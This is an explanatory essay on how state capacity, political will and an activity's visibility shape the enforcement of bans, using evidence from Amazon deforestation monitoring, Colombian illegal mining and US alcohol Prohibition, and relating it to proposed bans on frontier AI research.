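# State Capacity and the Enforcement of Bans on Industries, Technologies and AI Research

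## What does a government need in order to shut down an industry?

A ban on an industry or technology is a law or decree that makes an activity illegal, either for everyone or for everyone without a special licence. Unlike a tax or a safety rule, a ban is meant to stop the activity, not just make it safer or more expensive. Some bans come close to doing so, while others leave a large illegal trade in place for as long as they last. During Prohibition in the United States, when federal law forbade making and selling alcoholic drinks, Americans broke the law "massively and openly" and could find alcohol in most of the country, according to *From Prohibition to Regulation*.

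The same kind of ban can also hold in one country and fail in another. When Levine described the world's drug laws in the early 2000s, every country made it a crime to produce or sell cannabis, cocaine and opiates outside limited medical uses, but he placed national policies on a continuum from heavy criminalisation to decriminalisation. Several countries have since legalised cannabis. Such differences depend partly on governments, which vary in what they can do and what they want to do, and partly on the activity, since some things are much easier to find and stop than others.

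The weight each part deserves matters for proposals to ban research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. Compute means both this computing work, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the chips that supply it. An AI research ban prohibits work that makes frontier AI more capable. It could cover large training runs, research on methods (for example, more efficient training techniques), or both. No worldwide ban of this kind exists, so most of the evidence on whether one could hold comes from bans on other things.

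### State capacity and its three parts

*State Capacity in Historical Political Economy*, by Dincecco and Wang, describes state capacity as a government's ability to attain its intended policy goals, whether economic, fiscal or otherwise. This ability doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, so a government with high capacity can enforce a foolish ban as well as a sensible one.

Political scientists have proposed many ways to divide the concept. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, reduce them to three parts that any modern state needs:

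- Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue (Hanson and Sigman call it extractive capacity). In the case of a ban, revenue pays for inspectors, police and courts, and for compensation if the government decides to offer any.
- Administrative capacity is the ability to gather information, keep records, inspect, license and prosecute through competent officials.
- Coercive capacity is the ability to compel obedience by police or military force throughout a territory.

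A government that outlaws a type of factory first has to find the factories and establish who owns them, which is easier if the owners already hold licences and pay taxes. Officials then have to deliver the order to close and check that production has ended. If an owner refuses, police have to be able to enter the site, even in regions where the government has little control. Officials also have to return months later to check that production has not restarted. A government that is good at only one of these steps will probably fail to keep the factories closed.

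The three parts also depend on one another. Taxes pay for police and officials, and collecting taxes requires records, trustworthy staff and some threat of punishment. This is one reason a poor government cannot make a ban enforceable with just a single large grant from abroad. The money would cover salaries at once, but reliable records and competent staff would take longer to develop.

### Deciding on a ban and carrying it out

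A ruler who can ban anything may still have little effect on what people do. In *The autonomous power of the state*, Mann (1984) introduced what became the standard way to explain this, a distinction between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's leaders can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. One of Mann's examples is the Chinese emperor, who in principle owned all of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout the territory. One example is taxing income at source, which modern states do routinely but no state could do before about 1850.

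The emperor had a great deal of despotic power but comparatively little infrastructural power. Mann compares rulers of this type to the Red Queen, who could have anyone at hand beheaded but found it much harder to reach people out of her sight. He found the reverse in contemporary capitalist democracies, where leaders face elections, courts and powerful interest groups, but their decisions take effect almost everywhere once made. Because the two kinds of power vary independently, a state can also have little of both, as medieval European kingdoms did, or a lot of both, as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did. Mann suspected a trade-off even in those two countries, noting that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain, whose government had far less despotic power.

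Despotic power helps a government enact a ban quickly over the objections of the people who will lose by it, while infrastructural power helps it make the ban effective in a distant province a year later. Mann judged democratic states to be strong in relation to individuals but weak in relation to dominant groups, which suggests that a democracy may find it harder to pass a ban on a rich industry than to enforce one.

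Mann also listed techniques that have extended the reach of states over the centuries, including literacy, standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. People outside the state can use these techniques too. Smugglers can use a new road as well as the police can, so bans do not automatically become easier to enforce as a society grows richer and better connected.

### What the capacity index measures

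Researchers cannot observe infrastructural power directly, so Hanson and Sigman estimate it from 21 indicators of a state's fiscal, administrative or coercive capacity. They combine these into a yearly score for 177 countries between 1960 and 2015. Some indicators are counts or amounts, such as tax revenue as a share of national income, military spending per person and police officers per thousand people. Others are expert ratings, such as the quality of the bureaucracy or the share of the territory that the state controls. Hanson and Sigman explain in *The State Capacity Dataset* that they use both types because each has its own weakness. Tax revenue partly reflects a political decision about tax rates, and experts may rate a bureaucracy more highly simply because the country's economy is growing. The score leaves out measures of corruption and elections, which Hanson and Sigman regard as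 separate matters.

The statistical model treats capacity as a hidden quantity that influences all the indicators at once. In its simplest version, the relationship for each indicator, in each country and year, is:

indicator = constant + (weight × capacity) + error

Each indicator has its own constant and weight, which stay the same across countries and years, while capacity varies by country and year. The model estimates all these unknowns by finding the values that best fit the whole set of observations. It can do this even though the typical country-year has data for 12 of the 21 indicators.

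Hanson and Sigman then tested whether fiscal, administrative and coercive capacity vary separately, by fitting models with one, two and three hidden quantities to the data. The models with two or three quantities did not detect separate variation. When they ran the estimation several times in parallel, only the runs with a single quantity consistently settled on the same answer. Hanson and Sigman conclude that the three capacities are distinct as ideas but closely linked in practice, so a state with real strength in one probably has at least some strength in the others.

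This is good evidence that the parts tend to go together across countries, but weaker evidence that a state cannot be strong in one part and weak in another in a particular case. Several indicators inevitably reflect two parts at once. Income tax, for example, brings in money but also takes a skilled administration to collect. Hanson and Sigman cite Cole (2015), who argued that administrative capacity helps states carry out human rights treaties while other kinds of capacity do not.

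The number of police officers per head has almost no correlation with the overall score (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the number of military personnel has a weak one (0.26). Hanson and Sigman suggest that the score may miss some of what security forces contribute, that weak or embattled rulers may recruit more of them, or that their training and organisation may matter more than their number. The World Bank's rating of a country's statistical system has the strongest correlation, at 0.83. The comparison somewhat favours ratings of administration, which make up a large part of the index and so tend to correlate with it. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a government can judge its readiness to enforce a ban by counting police.

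### Why a national score says little about one agency

A country's score is an average over many activities, but a ban usually depends on one or two agencies. Hanson and Sigman cite research by Bersch, Praça and Taylor that found wide differences between agencies within Brazil's government. They also cite Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope (how many things it tries to do) and its strength (how well it does them). He describes the United States as fairly limited in scope but very strong within it. Such a government can have an excellent tax office but no one who knows how to inspect a particular industry.

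The closest evidence on how well the national score predicts the work of a single service comes from a test of postal systems. Chong and colleagues sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries, and about 60 percent came back. Hanson and Sigman compared the results with their index, which runs from −2.31 to 2.96. After adjusting for income, they found that countries one point higher on the index returned about 21 percentage points more of the letters. The national score is therefore informative, but the score and income together explained only 45 percent of the variation between countries. Returning a letter is also a routine task that every postal service has performed for generations, and a new agency that must find people who are hiding from it has no such experience. None of the 21 indicators in the index measures the inspection of any specific industry.

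A one-point rise in the capacity index is associated with a shadow economy (legal production that people hide from the authorities) that is smaller by about two percent of national income. This effect is modest for such a large difference in capacity, and it concerns lawful goods, so it is only suggestive evidence about banned ones.

Dincecco and Wang accept that measuring capacity across all the major agencies would be ideal, but add that this is often difficult in practice. The Hanson and Sigman scores, which Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) republishes, stop at 2015, so they can show which countries had broadly capable governments then. Whether a given country could enforce a given ban today depends on the staff, legal powers, records and budget of the agency that would enforce it.

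### Unable or unwilling?

A state may be capable of enforcing a law against street vending even if vendors fill the pavements. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, studied laws such as this in Latin America and argued that politicians often choose not to enforce them. She calls this forbearance, which she defines as intentional and revocable leniency toward violations of the law.

Holland's definition is a sequence of tests. If the government lacks the staff or money to punish offenders, enforcement is weak. If it has the means and politicians want the law enforced, enforcement is effective. If it has the means but politicians prefer not to use them, the case is forbearance, provided they have kept the right to punish and could still change their minds. If they have formally given up that right, the activity is in effect legal. Holland's example of forbearance in a rich country is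 President Obama's 2012 decision to suspend the deportation of young people who had come to the United States illegally as children. The immigration authorities had the agents, the budget and the legal duty to deport them.

Elections can give politicians a reason not to enforce a law. Holland studied this with laws against squatting and street vending. In a survey experiment in Bogotá, she found that 60 percent of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce such laws served their interests, compared with 25 percent for a candidate who planned to enforce them. In Lima, she examined more than 300 local campaign platforms and found promises of leniency throughout the poor districts. But an industry with rich owners would seek leniency in other ways. Holland finds it unsurprising that the wealthy can use "power, money, and lawyers" to bend enforcement in their favour.

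It is not always possible to tell inability from unwillingness, as Holland (2016) acknowledges in *Forbearance*. A government that does not want to enforce a law can underfund the responsible agency until it really is unable to act, so a small enforcement budget may reflect weak will as much as weak capacity. States that struggle with routine work can also sometimes manage a dramatic crackdown, so a week of raids is poor evidence that a ban will last. The pattern of enforcement is a useful clue, because Holland expects a state that lacks resources to enforce a law poorly across the board. If the same agency prosecutes factories that steal electricity but ignores poor households that do so, the leniency is a choice. *Forbearance* also develops several more formal methods for distinguishing inability from unwillingness.

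The remedies also differ. Training, equipment and money can help a government that wants to enforce a ban but can't. They will do very little when a capable government is unwilling, because it needs a reason to change its mind.

### Banning sale, production or research

Governments can ban different stages of an industry, and each stage gives enforcers something different to look for. When sale is banned, they look for transactions. Sellers have to make themselves known to buyers, so undercover officers can often find them too, but there may be a great many sellers, and neither party to a sale has much reason to report it. When production is banned, enforcers look for the places where people make things and for the equipment, raw materials and waste involved. Drug laws usually cover both stages, and Levine noted that most countries also punished the possession of small amounts.

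A country's success in closing shops or factories is only partial evidence that it can stop research, whose main product is knowledge. Some research needs large, expensive facilities, which enforcers can look for much as they would look for a factory, but other research needs little more than trained people and ordinary computers. It may have no customers, and its results can be emailed across a border. Once someone has published a method, closing the laboratory that discovered it does not stop others from using it. But much research depends on the hope of selling something later, so even a ban that covers only sales can reduce research.

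### Two roles for state money

One use of public money is to detect and punish breaches of a ban. Caulkins (2025) accepts that prohibitions often shrink a market, but points out that enforcement can also make the remaining activity more harmful and create incomes for criminals.

A government may also fund the activity it wants to stop. Governments pay for a great deal of scientific research, and they own or subsidise companies in many industries. Where a government is the main funder, it can stop much of the work by ending the funding. This takes far less capacity than policing, because officials already know who receives the money, they don't need search warrants, and recipients already have to justify their spending.

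Withdrawing funds only affects people who depend on them. Scientists who lose a grant may find a private sponsor or move to a country that will support them. A government that wants to stop them altogether then needs a legal prohibition and a budget to enforce it. The fact that officials easily ended a publicly funded programme is therefore little evidence that they could close a profitable private industry.

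### What makes an activity easier to stop

In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) examined international campaigns against activities including piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking and aircraft hijacking. He concluded that success depends on commitment to the norm, the resources for enforcement, and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement. Commitment corresponds roughly to political will and resources to capacity, while vulnerability is a property of the activity itself. Many campaigns have led to criminal laws across much of the world, but Nadelmann argued that whether the activity then shrinks to a small remnant depends primarily on its nature and its susceptibility to criminal justice.

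Five features make an activity more vulnerable:

- It takes place at few sites. A small team of inspectors can visit thirty large plants every month. No government can inspect every kitchen.
- It needs visible equipment. Big buildings, heavy power lines, smoke or open fields allow officials to find a site without an informant, sometimes from the air.
- It depends on scarce inputs. If only a handful of suppliers make an essential part or material, a government can watch the suppliers instead of the much larger number of users.
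- Demand for it is weak. When few people want the product, or want it only mildly, illegal suppliers earn too little to justify the risk.
- Substitutes are available. Customers who can get something similar by lawful means have less reason to seek out an illegal supplier, and workers and owners who can move into another business have less reason to resist.

The last two features affect how buyers respond when enforcement raises the price. Many will give up the banned product after a small increase if there is a good substitute. Otherwise they pay more, and the extra money goes to whoever is still willing to supply them. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2005) shows formally for drugs that the less demand or supply responds to price, the more it costs society to cut production further through tougher enforcement.

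These features can make up for a shortage of capacity. A government with few inspectors may be able to close an industry of a dozen large plants, while a far more capable one may fail to suppress a product that people badly want and can make at home. The features can also conflict. An activity may use equipment that is easy to spot, but demand may be so strong that suppliers rebuild after every raid or move elsewhere. Researchers call such a move displacement, a term that also covers a shift to another product or a hidden form.

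These features are not permanent either. Nadelmann observed that technology can change both an activity and how exposed it is to the police. Equipment that once filled a hall may later fit in a garage, and a ban that relied on inspectors finding the hall will then need another method of enforcement. Technology can also help enforcers, as when satellite images reveal sites that no patrol would have reached.

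## How much enforcement does extra money buy?

Extra money for enforcing a ban mostly pays for inspections. Whether they reduce the banned activity depends on how a firm weighs the risk of punishment against the profit from carrying on. The economist Gary Becker, who founded the modern economic study of crime in the 1960s, treated this choice as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a firm complies with a ban when:

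probability of punishment × penalty > gain from breaking the ban

This condition assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit, knows the odds and keeps the gain even if inspectors catch it. Real firms often misjudge the odds, and some obey a law because it is the law. The condition is still useful for working out what a budget can do.

The enforcement budget affects the probability. Dividing the budget by the cost of an inspection gives the number of inspections a year, and dividing that by the number of sites gives the chance that inspectors will visit any particular one. Inspectors also miss some violations, so the last step is to multiply by the detection rate, which is the share of violations that an inspection catches:

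probability of punishment = budget ÷ cost per inspection ÷ number of sites × detection rate

### An illustrative example

Suppose a firm in a hypothetical industry gains $2 million a year by breaking a ban, and the annual penalty is $10 million. The expected penalty equals the gain when the probability of punishment is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. If an inspection catches 80 percent of violations, inspectors have to visit a quarter of the sites each year, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. With 500 sites, this means 125 inspections a year, which cost $5 million at $40,000 each. An otherwise identical industry with 100 times as many sites, or 50,000, would need 12,500 inspections a year, which would cost $500 million.

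A heavier penalty can replace some inspections. If the government doubled the fine to $20 million, the required probability would fall to 0.1, and 63 inspections would be enough for 500 sites. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If it has only $5 million in assets, a $20 million fine deters it no more than a $5 million one, and the required probability rises to 0.4. The threat of prison avoids this limit, but only if police can find the owners and prosecutors can convict them.

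When all firms are alike, extra money has an abrupt effect. A budget of $4.5 million produces a probability of 0.18, so every firm continues to break the ban, while anything above $5 million makes all of them stop. The effect is more gradual in practice because firms differ. If half of the 500 sites gain $1 million from breaking the ban and the other half gain $4 million, deterring the first group takes $2.5 million and deterring everyone takes $10 million. The cost of deterring the second group may fall once the first has stopped, because inspectors can concentrate on the remaining 250 sites. It may also rise, because the remaining firms have fewer competitors and can charge more. An extra million dollars can therefore deter many firms or very few, depending on how close they already are to stopping.

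### Hidden sites, bribes and slow courts

The example assumes that inspectors have a complete list of sites. If 500 illegal sites are hidden among 50,000 similar buildings, and inspectors cannot tell them apart from outside, they have to visit 12,500 buildings to reach a quarter of the illegal ones. The ban then costs $500 million a year to enforce even though the industry is small. What determines the cost is the number of places where the activity could be going on. (For the same reason, the cost of enforcing an AI research ban would depend partly on how easily developers could hide a data centre.)

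A government could save money by inspecting only the sites it knows about, but then owners of unknown sites would face no risk. Owners of known sites can also disguise what they do there. If disguise reduces the detection rate from 80 to 20 percent, inspectors have to visit all 500 sites every year, at a cost of $20 million. If the rate falls any further, one visit a year is no longer enough.

Bribery reduces the penalty a firm can expect if it is caught. Suppose half of the inspectors will overlook a violation for $1 million. A firm that is caught then loses $5.5 million on average instead of $10 million, so the government needs 228 inspections, which cost $9.1 million. If every inspector takes the bribe, inspecting every site in the country once a year deters no one, because each firm pays at most $1 million and still gains at least $2 million.

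The price of a bribe may affect how much illegal activity takes place. In *Local incentives and national tax evasion*, Saavedra and Romero (2017) studied a Colombian reform that redistributed revenue from mining royalties. They expected illegal mining to increase because miners could now satisfy local authorities with a smaller bribe. They used satellite images to detect mines and Peru as a comparison, and found that illegal mining rose by 4.47 percentage points as a share of the mining area. This fits their theory, but they measured mining, not bribes, so other effects of the reform could also explain the increase.

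Slow courts make the penalty a weaker deterrent. If a firm expects to pay the $10 million in five years, and discounts future costs by 15 percent a year, the penalty is equivalent to only about $5 million today. The government then needs 252 inspections, twice as many as before. Adding the bribery from the earlier example raises this to 419, at a cost of nearly $17 million. If the firm can also keep operating until the case ends, it gains another $10 million in those five years, as much as the penalty. A government in this position may get more from hiring judges, or letting inspectors impose penalties on the spot, than from hiring more inspectors.

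### Satellite alerts in the Brazilian Amazon

Information can make enforcement cheaper by showing inspectors where to go. If 500 of 50,000 buildings are illegal sites, a perfect list of those sites would cut the annual cost from $500 million to $5 million. No real government has such a list, but Brazil came closer to one when it began to monitor the Amazon by satellite.

Brazilian law forbids most forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon, which covers about 4.2 million square kilometres. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, enforces the law. Until the early 2000s it relied mainly on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline, so officers often reached a clearing after the people responsible had left. In 2004 Brazil introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite images of the same place over time and issues an alert, with coordinates, wherever forest seems to have disappeared.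 The alerts came every two weeks at first, and from 2011 Brazil's space research institute processed the images daily.

The speed mattered because Ibama's most painful penalties depend on catching people in the act. Officers who arrive during the clearing can seize or destroy the tractors, an immediate and large loss for the offender. Owners rarely leave expensive machinery behind once the work is done, so officers who arrive later may have nothing to seize.

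The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because agencies send officers to the places with the most crime. Municipalities with many officers therefore tend to have a lot of forest clearing too, and a simple statistical comparison shows almost no relationship between enforcement and deforestation. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) gets around this problem by using cloud cover. The satellite cannot see through clouds, so DETER issues no alerts for the land underneath, and Ibama is less likely to send officers there. A cloudy year therefore reduces enforcement in a municipality for reasons unrelated to how much forest people are clearing.

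The study covered 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. As a measure of enforcement, it used the number of fines for deforestation, since officers almost always issue a fine when they find an illegal clearing, whatever other penalties they impose. The analysis had two steps:

- The first step estimated how clouds affect enforcement. When cloud cover rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the number of fines fell by nearly 25 percent of its average.
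- The second step estimated how this change in enforcement affected clearing the following year. On average, Assunção and colleagues found that increasing enforcement by half reduced deforestation by about 25 percent.

Cloudy weather could also affect clearing directly, for example because rain makes the work harder. The researchers therefore adjusted for rainfall and temperature, as well as for crop prices and lasting differences between municipalities. They also found that cloud cover in a future year was not related to clearing in the current year, as one would expect if clouds affect clearing only through enforcement.

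The design is strong, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a reduction of about 2 percent to one of about 48 percent. Assunção and colleagues also could not tell whether enforcement worked because landholders decided that clearing was too risky, as Becker's model predicts, or because they lost the machines they needed to continue. An earlier version of the paper, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon*, reported that displacement to neighbouring areas did not drive the results.

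They estimated how much forest people would have cleared from 2007 to 2016 under different levels of enforcement. The estimates were 338,000 square kilometres with no enforcement and 279,000 with enforcement at its level before DETER, compared with an actual 69,500. This suggests that the older, poorly targeted enforcement would have achieved fairly little. However, the second estimate attributes the whole increase in fines after 2004 to DETER, although the government introduced other new enforcement procedures in the same plan. Both estimates also assume that the effect of enforcement is the same when enforcement is far below its usual level.

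The combined budgets of Ibama and the space research institute came to about $6.85 billion for the period, or roughly $25,500 for each square kilometre of forest saved. This overstates the cost, because both organisations did a lot of other work. It is also an average, so it does not show what the next million dollars would buy. Neither does the main estimate, which concerns the presence of officers rather than spending. A 50 percent larger budget produces 50 percent more enforcement only if the agency can hire, train and transport additional officers at the same cost as the existing ones.

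### What changes in Ibama's budget can show

In 2019 the Brazilian government proposed halving the 2020 budget for environmental monitoring and enforcement. Climate Policy Initiative, in *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* (2019), estimated that this could increase deforestation in the Amazon by 45 percent. The figure is a projection from earlier evidence, so it doesn't directly test the effect of a budget cut. It also depends on how a cut in money translates into a cut in enforcement. An agency that has to keep paying salaries, for example, may save mostly on fuel and flights, so halving its budget could reduce field operations by more than half.

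Results from Assunção and colleagues (2023) suggest a somewhat smaller effect. If the relationship they found holds equally in reverse, halving enforcement would increase clearing by roughly 25 to 30 percent. Their estimate is imprecise enough that the two figures are compatible.

Brazil's annual satellite survey recorded more clearing after 2019, with a peak in 2021, followed by large falls in 2023 and 2024 under a new government. These swings do not show how much enforcement extra money buys, because a change of government can alter an agency's budget, staffing and instructions all within a few months. President Bolsonaro, who held office from 2019 to 2022, openly criticised environmental fines, while his successor promised to revive enforcement. If officers issue fewer fines after a budget cut, they may lack the means to reach offenders, or their superiors may not want them to try. The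 second would be a case of what Holland calls forbearance.

The later record is therefore consistent with weaker enforcement leading to more deforestation, but it cannot show how much of the change came from money or staff. The cloud study is better evidence on this point, even though it ends in 2016, because clouds do not depend on who is president.

### Letters about illegal mines in Colombia

Ibama's officers generally had the authority and the equipment to act on an alert. The economist Santiago Saavedra tested the effect of information where local officials may prefer to ignore violations. In *Illegal activity's response to revealing its existence* (2017), he registered a randomised trial in Colombian municipalities with mining potential. He used machine learning to predict mine locations from satellite images, and randomly divided the municipalities into four groups. He informed only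 the local government in 200 municipalities, only the national authorities in another 200, and both in a further 200. He informed no one about the remaining municipalities, which served as the control group.

Saavedra sent letters in 2017, 2019 and 2021. Each letter gave the coordinates of five predicted mines in the municipality and asked the recipient whether there was any mining there. He measured the results with a separate United Nations dataset, in which experts had checked images of gold mining areas. He counted mining outside a legal title as illegal.

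Illegal mining fell in the locations disclosed in the letters and in adjacent areas. In an interview with the International Economic Association, *Featured economist, February 2026* (2026), Saavedra put the reduction at 11 percentage points. The effect was similar whether he had informed the local government, the national authorities or both.

However, some of the illegal mining moved to parts of the same municipalities that were further from the disclosed locations. In a 2023 summary of the trial, Saavedra wrote that this shift made the net reduction one third smaller, but in the 2026 interview he said that about half of the activity had moved elsewhere. When he compared whole municipalities instead of small areas within them, the estimated reductions ranged from about 2 to 7 percentage points, and none was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. EconPapers' *Details about Santiago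 Saavedra* still lists the experiment only as a working paper. The evidence that the letters reduced illegal mining locally is fairly good, but the evidence for an overall reduction is weaker.

Gabriel Englander concludes in the World Bank's *Failing and succeeding at reducing illegal extraction with information* that some local authorities may have been protecting illegal miners, and that the letters worked mainly by threatening to expose them rather than by telling officials where to look. Accurate letters did not reduce mining much more than inaccurate ones. Local officials were also less likely than national ones to acknowledge a mine when it was illegal, and their answers were no less accurate for remote sites, which an honest official would presumably find harder to check.

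Saavedra gave the IEA a similar explanation. The authorities already knew about the mining, he said, but now the miners knew that someone else knew too, which made punishment more likely. In terms of the deterrence condition, the letters seem to have increased the chance that a violation leads to a penalty more than the chance that officials find it. This is encouraging for governments that struggle with corruption, since a letter costs far less than a new inspectorate. But outsiders can expose officials for ignoring a violation only if they can see the violation themselves.

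### When information can replace staff

Information reduces the number of staff a government needs when searching takes up most of their time. Forest clearing in the Amazon is a good example, because the area is enormous, the damage is visible from space and cleared land can't be moved. An alert can save weeks of patrols, but officers still have to seize equipment such as tractors. The Brazilian results come from an agency whose officers travelled to the sites and imposed penalties.

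Better information may have no effect if an agency cannot respond to it. Englander has repeatedly studied whether new data on the movements of fishing vessels reduce illegal fishing, and has found no effect. This may be because officials never see the data, do not trust them, or cannot act on them, for instance when patrol boats have no fuel.

The Colombian trial met some of the same obstacles. In 2017, about 41 percent of the local governments that received letters checked the locations. Another 5 percent replied that they lacked the money or staff, and two said they feared armed groups in the area. The national authorities also checked their locations that year, but not in 2019 or 2021, because verifying 2,000 places took too much time and the official who had done the work in 2017 had left. A computer can easily produce more predictions, but each one adds to the work of the people who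 check them.

Fundación Ideas para la Paz writes in *Monitoreo de delitos ambientales a través de imágenes satelitales y machine learning* that satellites and machine learning can now reveal an environmental crime in Colombia within hours, so the authorities' difficulty is responding promptly. The foundation cites an estimate that the country has about 150,000 hectares of open-pit mining, 62 percent of it illegal. Where officials can already see so many violations, an extra dollar probably achieves more when spent on officers and prosecutors than on sharper images.

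Offenders can also adapt to a monitoring system once they know how it works. DETER's original images had a resolution of 250 metres, so people who cleared small patches had a better chance of escaping notice. Miners could in principle move underground, although Saavedra thought this unlikely because of the expense. Where hiding is easy, remote monitoring is much less useful, and the government has to rely on informants, records and searches, all of which require skilled staff. Even where hiding is hard, one round of information is not enough. Saavedra describes enforcement as a constant game of cat and mouse, because much of the mining that left the targeted locations reappeared elsewhere.

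## Why have bans on alcohol been so hard to enforce?

The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933, and the Indian state of Bihar has banned alcohol since April 2016. Both governments soon closed the legal industry, but neither ended drinking. Officials can close a licensed brewery with an order and a few visits because it has an owner, an address and a licence it can lose. Ending drinking is harder because the government also has to stop unlicensed suppliers from replacing the brewery for as long as customers still want to drink.

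### Closing the legal industry

US officials knew where to find the alcohol industry before Prohibition began. From 1862 until the First World War, every brewery and distillery operated under a federal licence and filed elaborate records, according to the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931). President Hoover had asked the Commission to investigate how well the law was working. The Commission's opposition to repeal makes its long account of failures more credible, but it also gave the Commission a reason to argue that better enforcement could succeed.

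The Commission credited Prohibition with some gains, such as higher productivity in factories and better living conditions in the families that social workers visited. It thought these came mainly from closing the saloons rather than from the attempt to stop all drinking. Union leaders attributed the higher productivity to shorter hours and better pay instead.

A ban on a heavily taxed industry reduces a government's income just as its enforcement costs rise. In the United States, alcohol had supplied more than a quarter of national revenue for many years before Prohibition. The Observer Research Foundation's *Bihar prohibition an unmitigated disaster* puts Bihar's alcohol tax revenue at 40 billion rupees in 2015–16 and estimates that the state lost about 400 billion over the next seven years, assuming that revenue would have kept growing. Bihar's ban also closed 21 alcohol plants and 5,500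 shops and bars and eliminated at least 35,000 direct jobs, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The addictive nature of bad policies*.

The US government could not close the whole industry, because factories needed alcohol for lawful purposes. In 1926 Lincoln Andrews, the Treasury official in charge of enforcement, testified that most bootleg liquor came from diverted industrial alcohol. Some breweries also stayed open to make a legal drink by removing the alcohol from beer, and a dishonest employee could fill the kegs before this step.

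### What the federal government and the states spent

The federal tax office enforced Prohibition at first. In 1927 Congress created a separate Bureau of Prohibition in the Treasury, and in 1930 the bureau moved to the Department of Justice. The table shows the spending and staff that the Commission reported for each fiscal year. Fiscal years ended on 30 June, so the first includes less than six months of Prohibition.

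| Fiscal year | Spending ($ million) | Enforcement staff | Annual staff turnover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.0 | 1,512 | 16 |
| 1921 | 7.0 | 1,372 | 96 |
| 1922 | 7.3 | 2,435 | 50 |
| 1923 | 9.0 | 2,012 | 48 |
| 1924 | 8.5 | 1,939 | 28 |
| 1925 | 10.5 | 2,320 | 24 |
| 1926 | 11.0 | 2,150 | 50 |
| 1927 | 12.5 | 2,577 | 38 |
| 1928 | 12.9 | 2,355 | 34 |
| 1929 | 13.6 | 2,784 | 31 |
| 1930 | 14.9 | 2,836 | 23 |

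The spending figures include a narcotics unit, which received about a tenth of the money. Even with that unit, the 1930 total was only about 12 cents for each of the country's roughly 123 million people. There was one member of the enforcement staff for every 43,000 residents.

The table leaves out the Coast Guard, the customs service and other agencies that helped enforce Prohibition. Prohibition enlarged the federal state partly by expanding these agencies. The Coast Guard enlisted about 3,000 additional men around 1925 to break up a line of ships that sold liquor just outside US waters. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year also rose, from about 5,300 in 1921 to over 14,000 in 1930, and liquor offenders made up about a third of those in the five main prisons.

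State spending on enforcement is much harder to establish. Only a few states had a separate prohibition department. The others left the work to their ordinary police and published no statewide figures on liquor arrests or convictions. Virginia set aside considerable sums for enforcement every year, but Illinois did so only for a time. New York repealed its state prohibition law in 1923 and several other states later did the same, leaving federal agents to do most of the enforcement in those states.

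Cities also spent more on policing. *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a study of 30 large cities in which police spending rose by 11.4 percent between 1920 and 1921, arrests for breaking the Prohibition laws roughly doubled, and the number of crimes rose by 24 percent. Cato treats this as evidence against the ban, but a comparison of two years cannot show what caused the increase in crime.

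### Poorly chosen agents and crowded courts

Congress exempted the first Prohibition agents from the civil service rules, which required applicants for federal jobs to pass an examination. Most agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year in 1920, too little to attract good candidates. Turnover was high among both agents and their leaders, and 184 men passed through the 48 posts of state director between 1921 and 1925. Agents received no special training until 1927. That year Congress brought them under the civil service rules, and 59 percent of those who took the examination failed.

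By June 1930 the US federal Prohibition service had made 17,972 appointments, and about one in eleven had ended in dismissal for bribery, extortion, theft or other misconduct. The Wickersham Commission warned that these were only the cases that came to light. It also doubted that better recruitment could end corruption while the money available for bribes so far exceeded any salary the government could realistically pay.

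Agents who made arrests sent their cases to federal courts that Congress had designed for a small number of serious matters. In 1930 those courts completed nearly eight times as many Prohibition cases as there were federal prosecutions of all kinds pending in 1914. Prosecutors in several cities coped by offering light penalties in exchange for guilty pleas, which accounted for more than eight-ninths of convictions. Across all federal courts, 41 percent of convictions led to imprisonment, but in three obviously congested urban districts only 4 to 6 percent did.

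State courts could be even more lenient. In St Louis in 1926, nearly 490 people were convicted of minor liquor offences, and only four went to prison. Judges suspended 93 percent of the fines. Large suppliers could treat such penalties as a business expense, so more arrests did little to deter them.

### How much did Americans drink?

Nobody recorded sales of illegal alcohol, so researchers have to estimate consumption from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level when the ban began, then rose to about 60–70 percent over the next several years. Consumption immediately after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and it later returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level.

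Each of these indirect measures of drinking can mislead. The most common is the death rate from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause. Deaths may fall quickly when people stop drinking, because the liver can recover. But new cases take years to develop, so the death rate may miss a later rise in drinking. Arrests for drunkenness respond sooner, but they also depend on how strict the police are and whether people drink in public or at home.

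Statistics on deaths from alcoholism may overstate how much people drank during Prohibition, because illegal alcohol was more dangerous. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020), in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that repeal at city level was associated with an 11.6 percent fall in deaths from accidents not involving cars, a category that includes accidental poisonings. If doctors recorded some poisonings as deaths from alcoholism, the alcoholism figures would overstate drinking.

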